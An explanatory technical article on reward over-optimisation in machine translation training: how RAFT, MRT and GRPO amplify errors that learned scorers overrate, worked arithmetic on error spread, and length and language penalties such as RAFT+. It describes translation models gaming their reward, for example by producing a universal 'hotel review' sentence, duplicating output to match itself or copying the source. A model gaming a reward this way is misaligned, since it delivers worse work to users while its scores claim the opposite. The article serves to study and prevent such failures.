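# Reward over-optimisation in machine translation training and the penalties used against it

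## How translation models are trained on a quality score

Developers train a translation model to raise the score that an automatic judge gives its translations. The judge is imperfect, and past some point the score keeps rising while the translations get worse. They may be in the wrong language, run too long, stop too early or repeat themselves. This failure is reward over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking. The usual remedy is a penalty. During training, a program checks each translation for such faults and lowers the score of any that has one.

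A neural translation model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source sentence and the tokens written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a translation y gives P(y|x), the model's probability for y given the source sentence x. The training methods below all shift probability from some translations to others.

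### From parallel text to a score

Training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning on parallel text, which pairs source sentences with translations. A human translation used as the standard answer is called a reference. Fine-tuning adjusts the network to make each reference more probable, token by token.

This works well but has two drawbacks, which *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) cites from earlier work. The first is that the network always continues a correct prefix during training, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. The second is that the training objective counts errors word by word, while people judge whole sentences.

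The more practical problem is that parallel text is scarce for most languages, while monolingual text is plentiful. A score that needs only the source sentence and the translation lets a model learn from monolingual text. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, fine-tuned the open language model Llama-2-7B on 2 million sentence pairs in English, Chinese and German, then trained it further on 85,000 source sentences without translations. In one such run, its average on BLEURT, an automatic quality score, rose from 67.6 to 70.5. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used only monolingual text for this later stage, with 250 sentences for each language direction.

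### What the scorers measure

The oldest scorers measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences. Both take little compute, and fluent nonsense is unlikely to score well on either. However, they give lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference, and BLEU penalises trivial and serious errors equally.

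Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. The relevant ones here are COMET, BLEURT, xCOMET and MetricX. Some need a reference translation. Training on monolingual text requires a quality estimation (QE) model, which scores a translation using only the source sentence. Google's MetricX-24 (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) accepts the source, a reference or both, so it can serve as a QE model or as a reference-based metric.

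The ratings come mostly from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe three kinds:

- Direct assessment (DA): raters, mostly not experts, give each translation a mark from 0 to 100. These ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs but are noisy.
- Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM): professional translators mark each error. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so 0 is a perfect score. The scale traditionally stops at 25. Only seven language pairs have such ratings in the data that Google used.
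- Error span annotation (ESA): experts mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT introduced it in 2024.

For most of the world's language pairs, a learned metric has no human ratings to train on and must extrapolate, which makes its scores agree less with human ratings. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, found that MetricX's rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.60 for translation between high-resource languages and 0.44 between low-resource ones. BLEU's correlations were lower, at 0.37 and 0.26.

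The scales differ, and one of them runs backwards:

| Scorer | Compares the translation with | Usual scale | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | a reference | 0 to 100 | higher |
| BLEURT | a reference | mostly 0 to 1, often printed times 100 | higher |
| COMET, xCOMET | the source and a reference; some versions the source alone | mostly 0 to 1, often printed times 100 | higher |
| COMET-QE-DA | the source | not confined to 0 to 1 | higher |
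| MetricX-24 | the source, a reference or both | 0 to 25 | lower |
| MetricX-24 used as a reward | the source | −25 to 0 | higher |

COMET-QE-DA is an older QE model trained on DA ratings; He and colleagues report scores from it such as 2.84 and 5.60. MetricX needs converting before it can be used as a reward, because training raises the reward and a higher MetricX score means more errors. Liu and colleagues flip the sign, which gives a range of −25 to 0. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) subtracts the score from 5. *Omnilingual MT* uses 1 − √(score/25), to bring it near xCOMET's scale. A MetricX score of 4 therefore becomes a reward of −4, 1 or 0.6 under these three conversions, and a penalty of 5 points would mean something different in each case.

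### Three ways to train on the score

The reward, written r(x, y), is the number that training tries to raise for translation y of source x. The objective is its average over the translations the model itself produces:

maximise over θ: E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training sentences and y sampled from P(y|x; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the expected value. A sentence has too many possible translations to list, so each method samples a few. The methods use only the number the scorer returns, so the scorer can be a black box.

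Suppose a model samples four translations of the German sentence "Der Zug kommt heute später". A scorer rates them on the −25 to 0 scale as follows.

| Candidate | Reward | RAFT | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The train is coming later today. | −2 | train on it | +1.4 |
| B. The train comes today more late. | −8 | discard | +0.2 |
| C. The train is coming today. | −10 | discard | −0.2 |
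| D. The bus came yesterday. | −16 | discard | −1.4 |

**RAFT**, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the simplest method. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in general. The model samples several candidates for each source sentence, the scorer ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked one as if it were a reference translation. The improved model then samples again. In the example, RAFT trains on candidate A and discards the others. Using Llama-2-7B, He and colleagues ran ten rounds, sampling eight candidates for each of 1,024 sentences per round.

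RAFT trains on the best-scoring candidate in a batch whether or not it is a good translation, so only the ranking of the scores matters. It would still have trained on A if D had scored −16,000, or if A had scored −7.9, just ahead of B.

**Minimum risk training (MRT)** is older and uses every candidate. Shen and colleagues brought it to neural translation in 2015. It treats a bad score as a loss and lowers the expected loss over a sampled set. To get an average over that set, MRT first rescales the model's probabilities so that they add up to 1 within it:

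Q(y|x) = P(y|x)^α / Σ P(y′|x)^α, summing over the sampled candidates y′

The exponent α controls how sharply Q favours the candidates that the model already finds likely. If Q gives each of the four candidates above a probability of 0.25, the expected reward is −9. Moving 0.1 of probability from D to A raises it to −7.6, and the gradient pushes the network in that direction. Shen and colleagues found that 100 samples per sentence were enough. They also added the reference translation to the set, so that training could always shift probability towards a good candidate. This is not possible with monolingual text, which has no reference translations.

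**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** came out of work on mathematical reasoning, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and GRPO saves that expense by comparing each output with the others for the same input. For a group of n candidates with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of candidate k is

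Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. In the example the mean is −9. The candidates lie 7 and 1 above it and 1 and 7 below it, which makes the standard deviation 5 and gives the advantages in the table. Training then makes A much more likely and D much less likely, and barely touches B and C.

GRPO limits how far one update can go. It multiplies each candidate's advantage by the ratio of the candidate's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. With Liu and colleagues' setting, the objective stops rewarding increases in candidate A's probability once its ratio passes 1.2, and stops rewarding decreases in candidate D's once its ratio drops below 0.8. The model then samples a new group.

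Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify trivial differences between translations. If four near-identical translations have rewards of −2.00, −2.06, −2.08 and −2.14, their advantages are again +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Differences that no human reader would notice, and that may be pure scorer noise, then affect learning as much as the difference between a correct translation and a serious mistranslation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this bias towards groups with little variation, and that some researchers drop the division for that reason. Dropping it, though, gives less weight to inputs where nearly every answer is wrong and a few are right, and those can be the most instructive.

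### The KL term

Most of these set-ups include a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. GRPO subtracts β times the divergence between the model in training and a fixed copy, usually the model as it stood before reward training began. RAFT can do something similar by ranking candidates on an adjusted reward:

r(x, y) − β log( P(y|x) / P₀(y|x) )

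with P₀ the starting model's probability. A translation that the starting model found almost impossible then needs a very high score to win. The starting model has learnt from real translations, so the idea is to keep training near the kind of text it already writes.

How much this restrains training depends on β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.01. By their formula, a translation that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model adds about 1.4 to the estimated divergence, which makes the penalty about 0.014. Advantages in GRPO are typically around 1 in size, so the penalty restrains training only lightly at that weight.

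### From BLEU to learned rewards

For years the reward was BLEU or a similar metric, so every training sentence still needed a reference translation. The gains were modest. Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT*, a blog post on that period, discusses a 2018 comparison in which reinforcement learning added little to well-tuned systems and most of the improvement came from extra monolingual text. Other critics suspected that the reward hardly mattered and that training only made the model's already likely outputs more likely. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) reported experimental evidence against this.

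*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT, a learned metric, as the reward. BLEU fell in three of four language pairs, but human raters found that the translations tended to convey the source more adequately. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes the pattern that followed, in which a new metric is validated against human ratings and then used as a reward. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tried MRT with each of six metrics and found that it collapsed with two of them, including BLEURT. He and colleagues then used QE models as the reward, so this stage of training no longer needed references.

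Developers now mostly combine several rewards. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO with xCOMET, a large language model as a second judge, a reward for correct terminology and a penalty for repetition. The rewards for TranslateGemma (2026) came from MetricX-24 as a QE model, a second QE model that marks individual errors, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model. Liu and colleagues add checks on word coverage and language to MetricX-24. *GRRM* (2026) instead trains a reward model to judge candidates relative to their group. MetricX-25 has been available since October 2025, but TranslateGemma and the work by Liu and colleagues both used MetricX-24.

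### What over-optimisation is

The general account of reward over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They wanted to measure how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for that, so they used the score of one large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and called it the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels and optimised language models against the smaller ones.

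The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold reward:

- picking the best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (β is not the KL weight above). The α term gives the early gain, and the β term reduces it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and optimising beyond that point makes the output worse. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data for the reward model also helped. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the turning point depends explicitly on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. It made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have,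 though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

In translation, over-optimisation occurs when the reward rises while true translation quality falls. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training sentences and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model gets a high reward on new sentences too. He and colleagues found that the reward kept rising on development data, which was separate from the training sentences, while BLEURT fell. More source sentences would cure overfitting, but they would not correct a reward that is wrong in the same way on every sentence. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting still fits the same general pattern, because the score on a finite sample is a faulty stand-in for what one wants.

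A noisy reward is not enough to explain over-optimisation either. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus random error unrelated to it. Some translations then get a high reward partly because the error happened to be in their favour, so choosing high-reward translations improves quality less than the reward suggests. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are normally distributed, each point of reward brings Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of quality. If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as much as the reward. This fraction is never negative, so noise of this sort cannot make translations worse as the reward goes up.

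Quality falls only if the scorer's errors are systematic and training moves the model towards them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a scorer may learn to favour longer answers because they were better among the examples people rated, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The training data for translation scorers also has gaps. Juraska and colleagues found in 2024 that the WMT ratings contain too few examples, or none, of certain bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source and translations with the end missing, so they had to create synthetic examples to train MetricX-24 to recognise them.

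## How training spreads translations that the reward overrates

Every scorer overrates some bad translations. A few of these barely change the average score when a developer compares two finished systems, but training searches for high-scoring outputs and teaches the model to produce more of them. The QE models that He and colleagues used as rewards rarely gave high scores to plainly wrong translations, yet those errors spread from round to round until some runs collapsed.

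### How a rare error multiplies

Suppose RAFT samples eight candidates for each source sentence, and 1% of the model's samples contain an error that the scorer always ranks first. The probability that a group of eight contains at least one such sample is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. RAFT trains on the top-ranked candidate in each group, so the error appears in 7.7% of the training examples, compared with 1% of the model's samples.

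If the model learned to reproduce exactly the mix it had just trained on, the next round would start from 7.7%. With a starting share p, the share after t rounds would be 1 − (1 − p)^(8^t):

| Round | Error starts at 1% of samples | Error starts at 0.01% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 47% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 99% | 5% |
| 4 | 100% | 34% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The rarer error stays below 1% for two rounds and takes over within the next three. He et al. saw a similar curve in practice, where translations in the wrong language or of the wrong length were rare in the early and middle phases of training, then surged.

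Errors spread more slowly in real training than in the table, because each round of fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way towards its new examples. If each round moved it a fifth of the way, an error that started at 1% would reach 2.3% after the first round and pass 50% in the seventh. He et al. ran ten rounds with one model and twenty with another, which would be enough for an error to spread that far.

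The error can spread without winning every time. While it is rare, a group of eight seldom holds more than one faulty candidate, so about 8p of the groups contain one. If that candidate wins with probability w, the error's share of the training examples is about 8pw, which is larger than p when w is above 1/8. The error dies out if w is below 1/8, but one that loses three times out of four still doubles its share each round at first.

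GRPO doesn't pick a single winner, but it also favours a rare overrated candidate. Suppose seven candidates score −4.0 and a faulty one scores −3.9. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even this small lead gives the faulty candidate an advantage of +2.6 and the others −0.4 each. Scores in real groups vary more, which shrinks the advantage, but slightly overrating an error can still reinforce it. The clipping described earlier only slows the growth in the faulty candidate's probability. At a factor of 1.2 per update, a hundredfold increase takes about 25 updates.

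The KL term does little to stop these errors from spreading, because the model already produces them occasionally. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, the penalty is only 0.036 when a faulty translation rises from 1% probability to near certainty.

Once an error is common, it is also hard to reverse, because both RAFT and GRPO need at least one good candidate in the group. If 92% of outputs have an error and errors occur independently, about half of all groups of eight have no good candidate.

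### BLEURT and the hotel review

Yan and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration in 2023. They trained ordinary models to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They then continued training with MRT, using one metric at a time as the reward and twelve candidates per sentence. The six metrics were BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, BERTScore, BARTScore and UniTE. BERTScore compares the words of two texts through a language model's internal representations, BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, and UniTE is another metric trained on human ratings.

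All six compared the translation with a reference in the English–German runs except BARTScore, which used the source sentence. For each run, Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest value of the metric they were optimising. From English into German, the scores changed as follows:

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% |
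| COMET | +13% | −15% |
| UniTE, with the reference only | +19% | −32% |
| UniTE, with source and reference | +22% | −39% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% |

A change of −100% means that BLEU went from 28.4 to zero. In the BLEURT run, COMET also fell, from a positive value to well below zero.

The numbers look this way because the model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. On the test set, it produced one German sentence 689 times, regardless of the source text, and a copy with one letter capitalised differently another 386 times. Together they make up 36% of the 3,003 outputs. The sentence reads like a hotel review, saying that the location was excellent and the staff were obliging, and it contains a garbled word, "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

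BLEURT is supposed to compare a translation with the reference, yet it gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference. Training can therefore collapse even when the reward has access to a human translation.

Training with BARTScore produced cruder outputs. From German into English, the model's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, which it produced 141 times. It produced a shorter version 137 times. In another configuration, a certain string of text, called a universal suffix, could be added to a correct translation without lowering its BARTScore.

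Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is the data used to train the translation model and the metric. The English–German training corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, with lines such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation model easily produces such sentences. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same kind of corpus, with many synthetic examples added, which may be why BLEURT does not penalise them. The second cause is how a metric measures quality. BARTScore uses the probability of a text under a language model, and simple repetition is highly probable.

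Both explanations are plausible. The evidence for the first is that the outputs resemble the corpus, and retraining without the reviews would test it directly. The damage also depended on the translation direction. Training with BLEURT as the reward collapsed from English into German and Chinese but stayed stable in all three directions into English. BLEURT peaked after 100 training steps from German into English, but kept rising for 5,750 steps from English into German, so the checkpoint with the best BLEURT score was a ruined model.

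### Degraded outputs and their scores

Most degraded outputs are less bizarre than the hotel review, and many are fluent. In a Chinese-to-English example from He and colleagues, the source is a heading about how to drink a brand of whisky. Liu and colleagues give several degraded Chinese translations of one English sentence about the shared aims of USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee.

| Requested language | Output | Score |
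|---|---|---|
| English | Correct translation of the heading | COMET-QE-DA 2.84 |
| English | The same heading, then five invented tips on sensible drinking | COMET-QE-DA 5.60 |
| English | A German version of the heading | COMET-QE-DA 4.58 |
| Chinese | A Korean translation | MetricX −2.36, xCOMET 97.90 |
| Chinese | An English paraphrase of the source | MetricX −3.08 |
| Chinese | A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry | MetricX −2.05, xCOMET 81.06 |
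| Chinese | A Chinese translation, a label, and the same translation again | MetricX −2.91, xCOMET 89.97 |

In the whisky example, both faulty outputs score higher than the correct one. The over-long version gets nearly twice the correct one's score, so RAFT would train on the drinking tips. The gymnastics examples don't include a score for a correct translation, so they don't show which output would score highest, but they do show that serious faults lower the score only slightly. MetricX deducts 2 to 3 points on a scale where −25 is the worst score, the same as it would for two or three minor errors.

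Of the three outputs with both scores in the table, MetricX rates the one with the invented clause best and xCOMET rates it worst. xCOMET rates the Korean output best. Changing the scorer can therefore change which fault training amplifies.

Repeating a translation can raise its score because of how the scorer receives its input. MetricX-24 and xCOMET read the source, the translation and, if there is one, the reference as one joined text. When a model writes its translation twice, the second copy sits where a reference would be, so the scorer compares the translation with itself and finds a close match. The Chinese text in the example never mentions gymnastics, but it matches its own copy perfectly. Liu and colleagues saw this behaviour take over completely in a very small model, but did not see it in their larger ones.

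A translation model can also earn a high reward by copying the source. Liu and colleagues report that a QE model gives a perfect score to an output that repeats the source sentence. This may be because the QE model learned to compare meanings across languages, and no translation is closer in meaning to the source than the source itself.

### Known biases of QE models

**Language.** The input to a QE model usually does not include the language the user asked for. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that CometKiwi, a widely used QE model from the COMET family, therefore cannot detect when a translation is in the wrong language.

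Even when the reward compares translations with a reference, a model loses very little by slipping into a closely related language. Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored them against references in each of the three languages with the version of COMET that uses references. Against Russian references, the Russian translations scored 0.853 and the Ukrainian ones 0.797. The Chinese ones scored 0.536, still above the 0.463 for random Russian sentences.

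Scorers may also give some languages higher scores than others for translations of equal quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a benchmark for comparing metrics across languages, found that MetricX scores differ between languages both in their range and in how far they fall when a translation gets worse. Training data can cause such differences. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples from COMET's training data, its average score for the same set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A reward model with this kind of bias may give an output a higher reward simply because of its language.

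**Empty and irrelevant output.** An empty translation conveys nothing and should score zero. For German-to-English translation, CometKiwi gave empty outputs an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.794 for a real system's translations and 0.447 for fluent but unrelated sentences. The empty output scored higher than the real translation for 8 of 550 source sentences (1.5%). This is close to the starting share in the example above, but training can spread empty outputs only if the model first produces some. Zouhar and colleagues think empty outputs score this high because COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations.

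In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated two effects of length. They first joined consecutive passages of professionally corrected translations, which they treated as free of errors, into texts of one to five segments. Quality did not change with length, so the scores should not have changed either. All six scorers they tested gave the five-segment texts lower scores in every language pair. MetricX-24 scores fell by 4 to 8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the equivalent of one or two minor errors.

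The length bias in MetricX-24 was traced to its training data, which contains few long texts without errors. Larger versions of the model were no better, but a version trained to predict errors per unit of length was less biased. This bias should do little harm in RAFT or GRPO, which compare candidates for the same source sentence.

The second effect matters more for these methods. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations. Each pair had a shorter and a longer translation of the same text, which two professional translators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased scorer would rate the shorter translation higher in half the pairs.

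| Scorer | Prefers the shorter version, from English | Prefers the shorter version, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without reference | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The bias varied more across language pairs than these averages show. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 76% of translation pairs from Japanese into English, but in only 42% from English into German. Gemini, a general-purpose language model, tended to favour longer versions, so a developer who replaces a QE model with such a judge may reverse the bias.

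A 56% preference is mild, but it can add up over repeated rounds. Suppose half of a model's translations are of the shorter kind, RAFT picks the better of two candidates, and the scorer prefers the shorter one 56.4% of the time when the two differ. If the model reproduced the selected mix each time, the shorter kind would make up 53% of its translations after one round and 79% after ten. None of the shorter translations would be worse than the longer ones in the translators' judgement, but the same pressure could continue until translations start to lose content.

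**Partial omissions and additions.** In *M²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared xCOMET and CometKiwi scores with an estimate of how much of the source meaning each translation preserved. Both metrics gave high scores to near-perfect translations and low scores to total failures. When a translation preserved between 30% and 80% of the meaning, the scores no longer tracked the loss reliably, and fluent translations with missing or invented content often scored high. The estimate came from a language model rather than people, though Wang and colleagues checked it separately.

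In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), a study of English and Greek, CometKiwi scored the correct translation above one with a single error in 99% of pairs with an omission and 99% of pairs with invented content. This seems to contradict the point above, but the error was the main difference between the translations in each pair. Sampled candidates can also differ in fluency, and a scorer that favours fluency can rate a smooth translation that leaves out a clause above a complete but clumsy one.

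The same study found that CometKiwi also sometimes missed errors in small details. It chose the correct translation in 89% of pairs when the error was a wrong number, 83% when it was in tense or aspect, and only 72% when it was a wrong date or time. General-purpose models for comparing sentence meanings, which were not trained to judge translations, reached at least 93% on dates and times. With CometKiwi, the translation with the wrong date or time scored at least as high as the correct one in 28% of pairs. Such a translation will come first less often in a group of eight than in a pair, but it needs to come first only one time in eight to spread.

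*LocQE* (2026), on the translation of software and product texts, reports that CometKiwi cannot detect non-breaking spaces and is not sensitive enough to errors in long numbers. Where the source contains a blank for the reader to fill in, CometKiwi may score a grammatical sentence with an invented word above a correct translation that keeps the blank.

### Warning signs during training

The reward rises in both good and bad runs, so a developer has to track other quantities from the first round, and should measure them in the sampled candidates as well as in finished translations. An error present in 1% of samples will rarely appear when the model outputs only its most probable translation. He et al. drew 8,192 samples per round, so such an error would appear about 80 times. An error present in 0.01% of samples would appear less than once per round on average, so checking a single round would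 not reliably find it.

The arithmetic above gives the most direct measure for any fault that a program can recognise, which is the fault's share among the winning candidates divided by its share among all candidates. If this ratio is above 1, selection favours the fault, even while it is still rare.

The **wrong-language rate** is the share of outputs in a language other than the one requested. It needs a separate figure for each language direction, because a collapse in one of many directions hardly changes the average. In one run by Liu and colleagues that used only a QE reward, the rate rose from 8% to 92%.

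The length ratio, which is the length of the translation divided by that of the source, can show both truncated and padded output. Its average can mislead because translations that are too long can offset those that are too short. The share of translations whose ratio falls outside a normal range for the language pair is more informative.

Different source sentences should nearly always get different translations. Yan and colleagues measured repetition with entropy, which is highest when every output is unique. On their English–German test set of 3,003 sentences, the human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum possible. The output of the model trained on BLEURT had 6.58 bits, the same as if it had used only about 96 different translations equally often.

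Repetition can also occur in short phrases, which a count of identical sentences misses. For a related task, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that they are harder to translate. The most frequent pair of adjacent words appeared 29 times in the original texts, and the top count was 30 after 2,000 training steps. By step 3,500, the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times. The reward already included terms for length, grammar and similarity to the original, but these did not prevent the repetition. Zogaj and colleagues used the earlier checkpoint, although later ones did better on the main objective.

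A second metric can show that the reward has stopped tracking quality, if it doesn't make the same errors as the reward. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model, such as COMET and UniTE, tend to rise and fall together. In one run by He and colleagues, which used a COMET-family QE model as the reward, COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18, and the outputs contained a lot of text in the wrong language. BLEU and chrF are useful for this check because they work so differently from learned metrics, but they need sentences with reference translations.

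A fall in BLEU is a reason to examine the translations more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are worse. Human raters found that the BLEURT-trained models in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* left out less of the meaning, even though BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese into English.

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small model to translate from English into Chinese with different rewards. The untrained model scored 52.1 on CometKiwi and 15.9 on BLEU. It reached 69.8 on CometKiwi and 24.3 on BLEU when CometKiwi was the reward, and 60.6 and 33.7 when BLEU was the reward. Both runs improved both scores, so the lower BLEU score of the CometKiwi run reflects the choice of reward more than a collapse.

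Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, interpret a similar divergence as over-optimisation. With only a COMET-type reward, BLEU dropped quickly while the reward stayed high, which they attribute to vague paraphrases and copied source words. The drop in BLEU is not enough to show this, because good paraphrases also lower BLEU. Counting copied words would test part of the claim, and a bilingual reader could check the rest in a sample of the outputs with the highest reward.

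## Checking length and language, and penalising what fails

He et al. examined the faulty translations that their QE models had rated highly and grouped the most common faults into two types, wrong length and wrong language. A program can detect both without analysing the translation's meaning. They added a check for each to RAFT and called the result RAFT+. Several later systems use versions of both checks.

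### The rule

RAFT+ flags a translation y of source x if either of these is true:

- The length ratio |y| / |x|, counted in tokens, falls outside an interval [L, U].
- A language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a text, names a language other than the one requested.

The reward then becomes

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if y is flagged, and r(x, y) otherwise

P should be so large that a flagged candidate never wins. The paper sets P to −∞, but this is a sign error, because subtracting −∞ would make flagged candidates win. With P at +∞, RAFT+ drops the flagged candidates and trains on the highest-scoring one that remains. In the whisky example, it would drop both the German version and the one with the invented drinking tips. The two checks also cover repetition, which He and colleagues treat as a length error, and copied source sentences, which they treat as a language error.

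A check can miss some errors and still stop them from spreading. With eight candidates per group, a rare error's share of the training examples is about 8w times its share of the samples, where w is the probability that a faulty candidate wins its group. If the check catches a fraction c of the faulty candidates, the factor drops to about 8w(1 − c). Even an error that the scorer always ranks first (w = 1) will die out if the check catches more than seven in eight of the faulty candidates.

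This calculation assumes that the check misses errors at random. If it always misses one form of an error, such as text that mixes two languages, that form spreads as fast as it would without the check.

### A narrow band of lengths

He and colleagues calculated [L, U] separately for each language pair, using the parallel text from supervised fine-tuning and the translation model's own tokeniser. A single interval for all languages would not work, because a length ratio that is normal for Spanish would suggest padding in English. In *HOMURA*, a study of translation for subtitles and dubbing, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a translation from Mandarin needs about 1.03 times as many syllables in English, 1.19 times in German and 1.49 times in Spanish.

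The interval covers only the most frequent 50% of length ratios in the fine-tuning data, so about half of the human translations in that data would fail the check. If a model learned to write translations of similar lengths, about half of its output would fail too.

RAFT can lose this many candidates because it needs only one good one per source sentence. If each of eight candidates passes with probability 0.5, four pass on average, and the chance that none does is 1 in 256. In a round of 1,024 sentences, about four would have no usable candidate.

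If scores are normally distributed and unrelated to length, the best of eight candidates is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the four that survive the check is about 1.0 above it. He and colleagues found that adding more candidates brought diminishing gains, so the quality loss may be modest.

RAFT+ would slow the spread of errors for a while even if it dropped candidates at random, because choosing from fewer candidates weakens selection. In the earlier example, an error that starts at 0.01% of samples and always wins reaches 96% in five rounds with groups of eight. With groups of four, it reaches 10% in five rounds and 81% in seven. He and colleagues trained for ten or twenty rounds, so smaller groups alone would have delayed this kind of collapse but not prevented it.

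The larger problem probably arises with particular sentences. Candidates for the same source tend to have similar lengths, so they often pass or fail together. If only one in ten candidates for a sentence passes, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail. The formula then gives them all a reward of −∞, which provides no basis for preferring one over another. The developer has to either skip the sentence, which removes unusual sentences from the training data, or train on a flagged translation.

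Limits on the ratio of translation length to source length are strictest for short sentences. With an interval of 0.9 to 1.2, a 30-token source allows translations of 27 to 36 tokens, but a 3-token source allows only translations of exactly 3 tokens. Cui and colleagues found rigid bounds brittle on short utterances for this reason, so they lowered the lower bound when the source was shorter than average.

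Their work also shows that a badly placed band can make translations lose meaning. They had several language models produce multiple translations from Mandarin into English and kept the most faithful one that had 0.8 to 0.9 times as many syllables as the source, if there was one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the share of translations within the band rose from 22% to 68%, but a score for preserving the source's main events fell from 0.943 to 0.903, and CometKiwi fell from 0.741 to 0.691. The model's unconstrained translations had averaged 1.36 times as many syllables as the source, so it had to compress heavily to fit the band. He and colleagues centred their band on common lengths, which should lose much less meaning.

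The check may not transfer well to another model. In the same comparison, the unconstrained language models that Cui and colleagues tested wrote more syllables than estimated for all three target languages. If a developer took the interval from human translations and applied it to a general-purpose model that had not been fine-tuned on them, far more than half of the model's candidates might fail.

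A wider interval penalises fewer good translations but lets more padding through. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026), which trains a model to write Thai from Chinese input, uses a much more lenient limit. Its length penalty starts only when an output is more than 2.5 times as long as the median output in the current batch, and reaches its maximum at 5 times the median. This catches runaway text but not truncated text. It can also miss a gradual increase in length, because the median rises when all the outputs get longer, whereas an interval taken from human translations stays fixed.

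Even the narrow interval of 0.9 to 1.2 lets some errors through. A complete 28-token translation of a 30-token source could gain eight tokens of invented content and still pass. A translation that omits one clause and invents another of the same length also passes.

### Identifying the language

For the language check, He and colleagues used Lingua, a free program that recognises 75 languages. Its developer tested it on 1,000 sentences and 1,000 single words in each language. The table gives its accuracy for the five languages in the experiments and two difficult ones.

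| Language | Whole sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100% | 100% |
| German | 100% | 74% |
| English | 99% | 55% |
| Ukrainian | 95% | 84% |
| Czech | 91% | 66% |
| Bosnian | 41% | 29% |
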